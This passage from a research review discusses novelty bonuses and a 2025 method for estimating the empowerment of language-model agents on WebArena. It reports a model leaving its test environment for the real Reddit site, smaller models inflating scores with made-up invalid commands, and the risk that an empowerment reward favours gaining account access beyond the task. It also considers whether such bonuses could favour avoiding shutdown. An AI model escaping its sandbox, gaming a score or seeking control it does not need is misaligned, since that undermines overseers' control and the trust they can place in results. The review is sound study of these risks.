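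In most of these designs, novelty also can't outweigh correctness. When only correct answers earn the bonus, novelty acts as a tie-breaker among them. In the maths experiments, each attempt ends when the model answers, so the model has no shutdown to avoid and no options to preserve. We can therefore learn little from these results about whether a novelty bonus would make a long-running agent value avoiding shutdown or preserving its options.

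None of the works discussed here reports training a deployed model with a novelty bonus. The main experiments trained open models with about eight billion parameters or fewer, although researchers at Meta, Microsoft and Tencent took part in some. Research papers are weak evidence of how companies train their own products, so it remains unclear whether any released model was trained with such a bonus.

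### Measuring an agent's empowerment

Researchers have used empowerment as a measurement for language-model agents as well as a training objective. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures effective empowerment, the control an agent actually exercises. This is the information that the agent's next action provides about the state a random number of steps later, given the current state. The method first converts text into vectors, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" count as nearly the same state. It then learns one score for how well a later observation fits the current observation and action, and another for how well it fits the current observation alone. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

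In two text games where the researchers could calculate the true empowerment values, the estimates ranked states well, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. The researchers then tested four models on WebArena, a set of imitation websites. Empowerment rose with task reward on three of the sites, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but not on the shopping site, where the tasks also required reasoning about prices. Across all sites combined, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures of varied behaviour reached at most 0.16.

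Some high scores had little to do with competence. In about 40% of its runs on the imitation Reddit, one model left the test environment, often for the real site. This raised its score even though it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, the smaller models scored higher because they made up invalid commands that produced many different error messages.

The researchers also removed the automatic login from one site, so that agents had to find a username and password on another page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and invalid ones −0.094. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative score reflects estimation error. The benchmark did not reward logging in, but the agents needed access for their tasks. The score therefore identified a moment when an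 agent gained control, but it is not evidence that the agent wanted control for its own sake. Using the same score as a reward would reward the agent for getting into the account whether or not its task required it.
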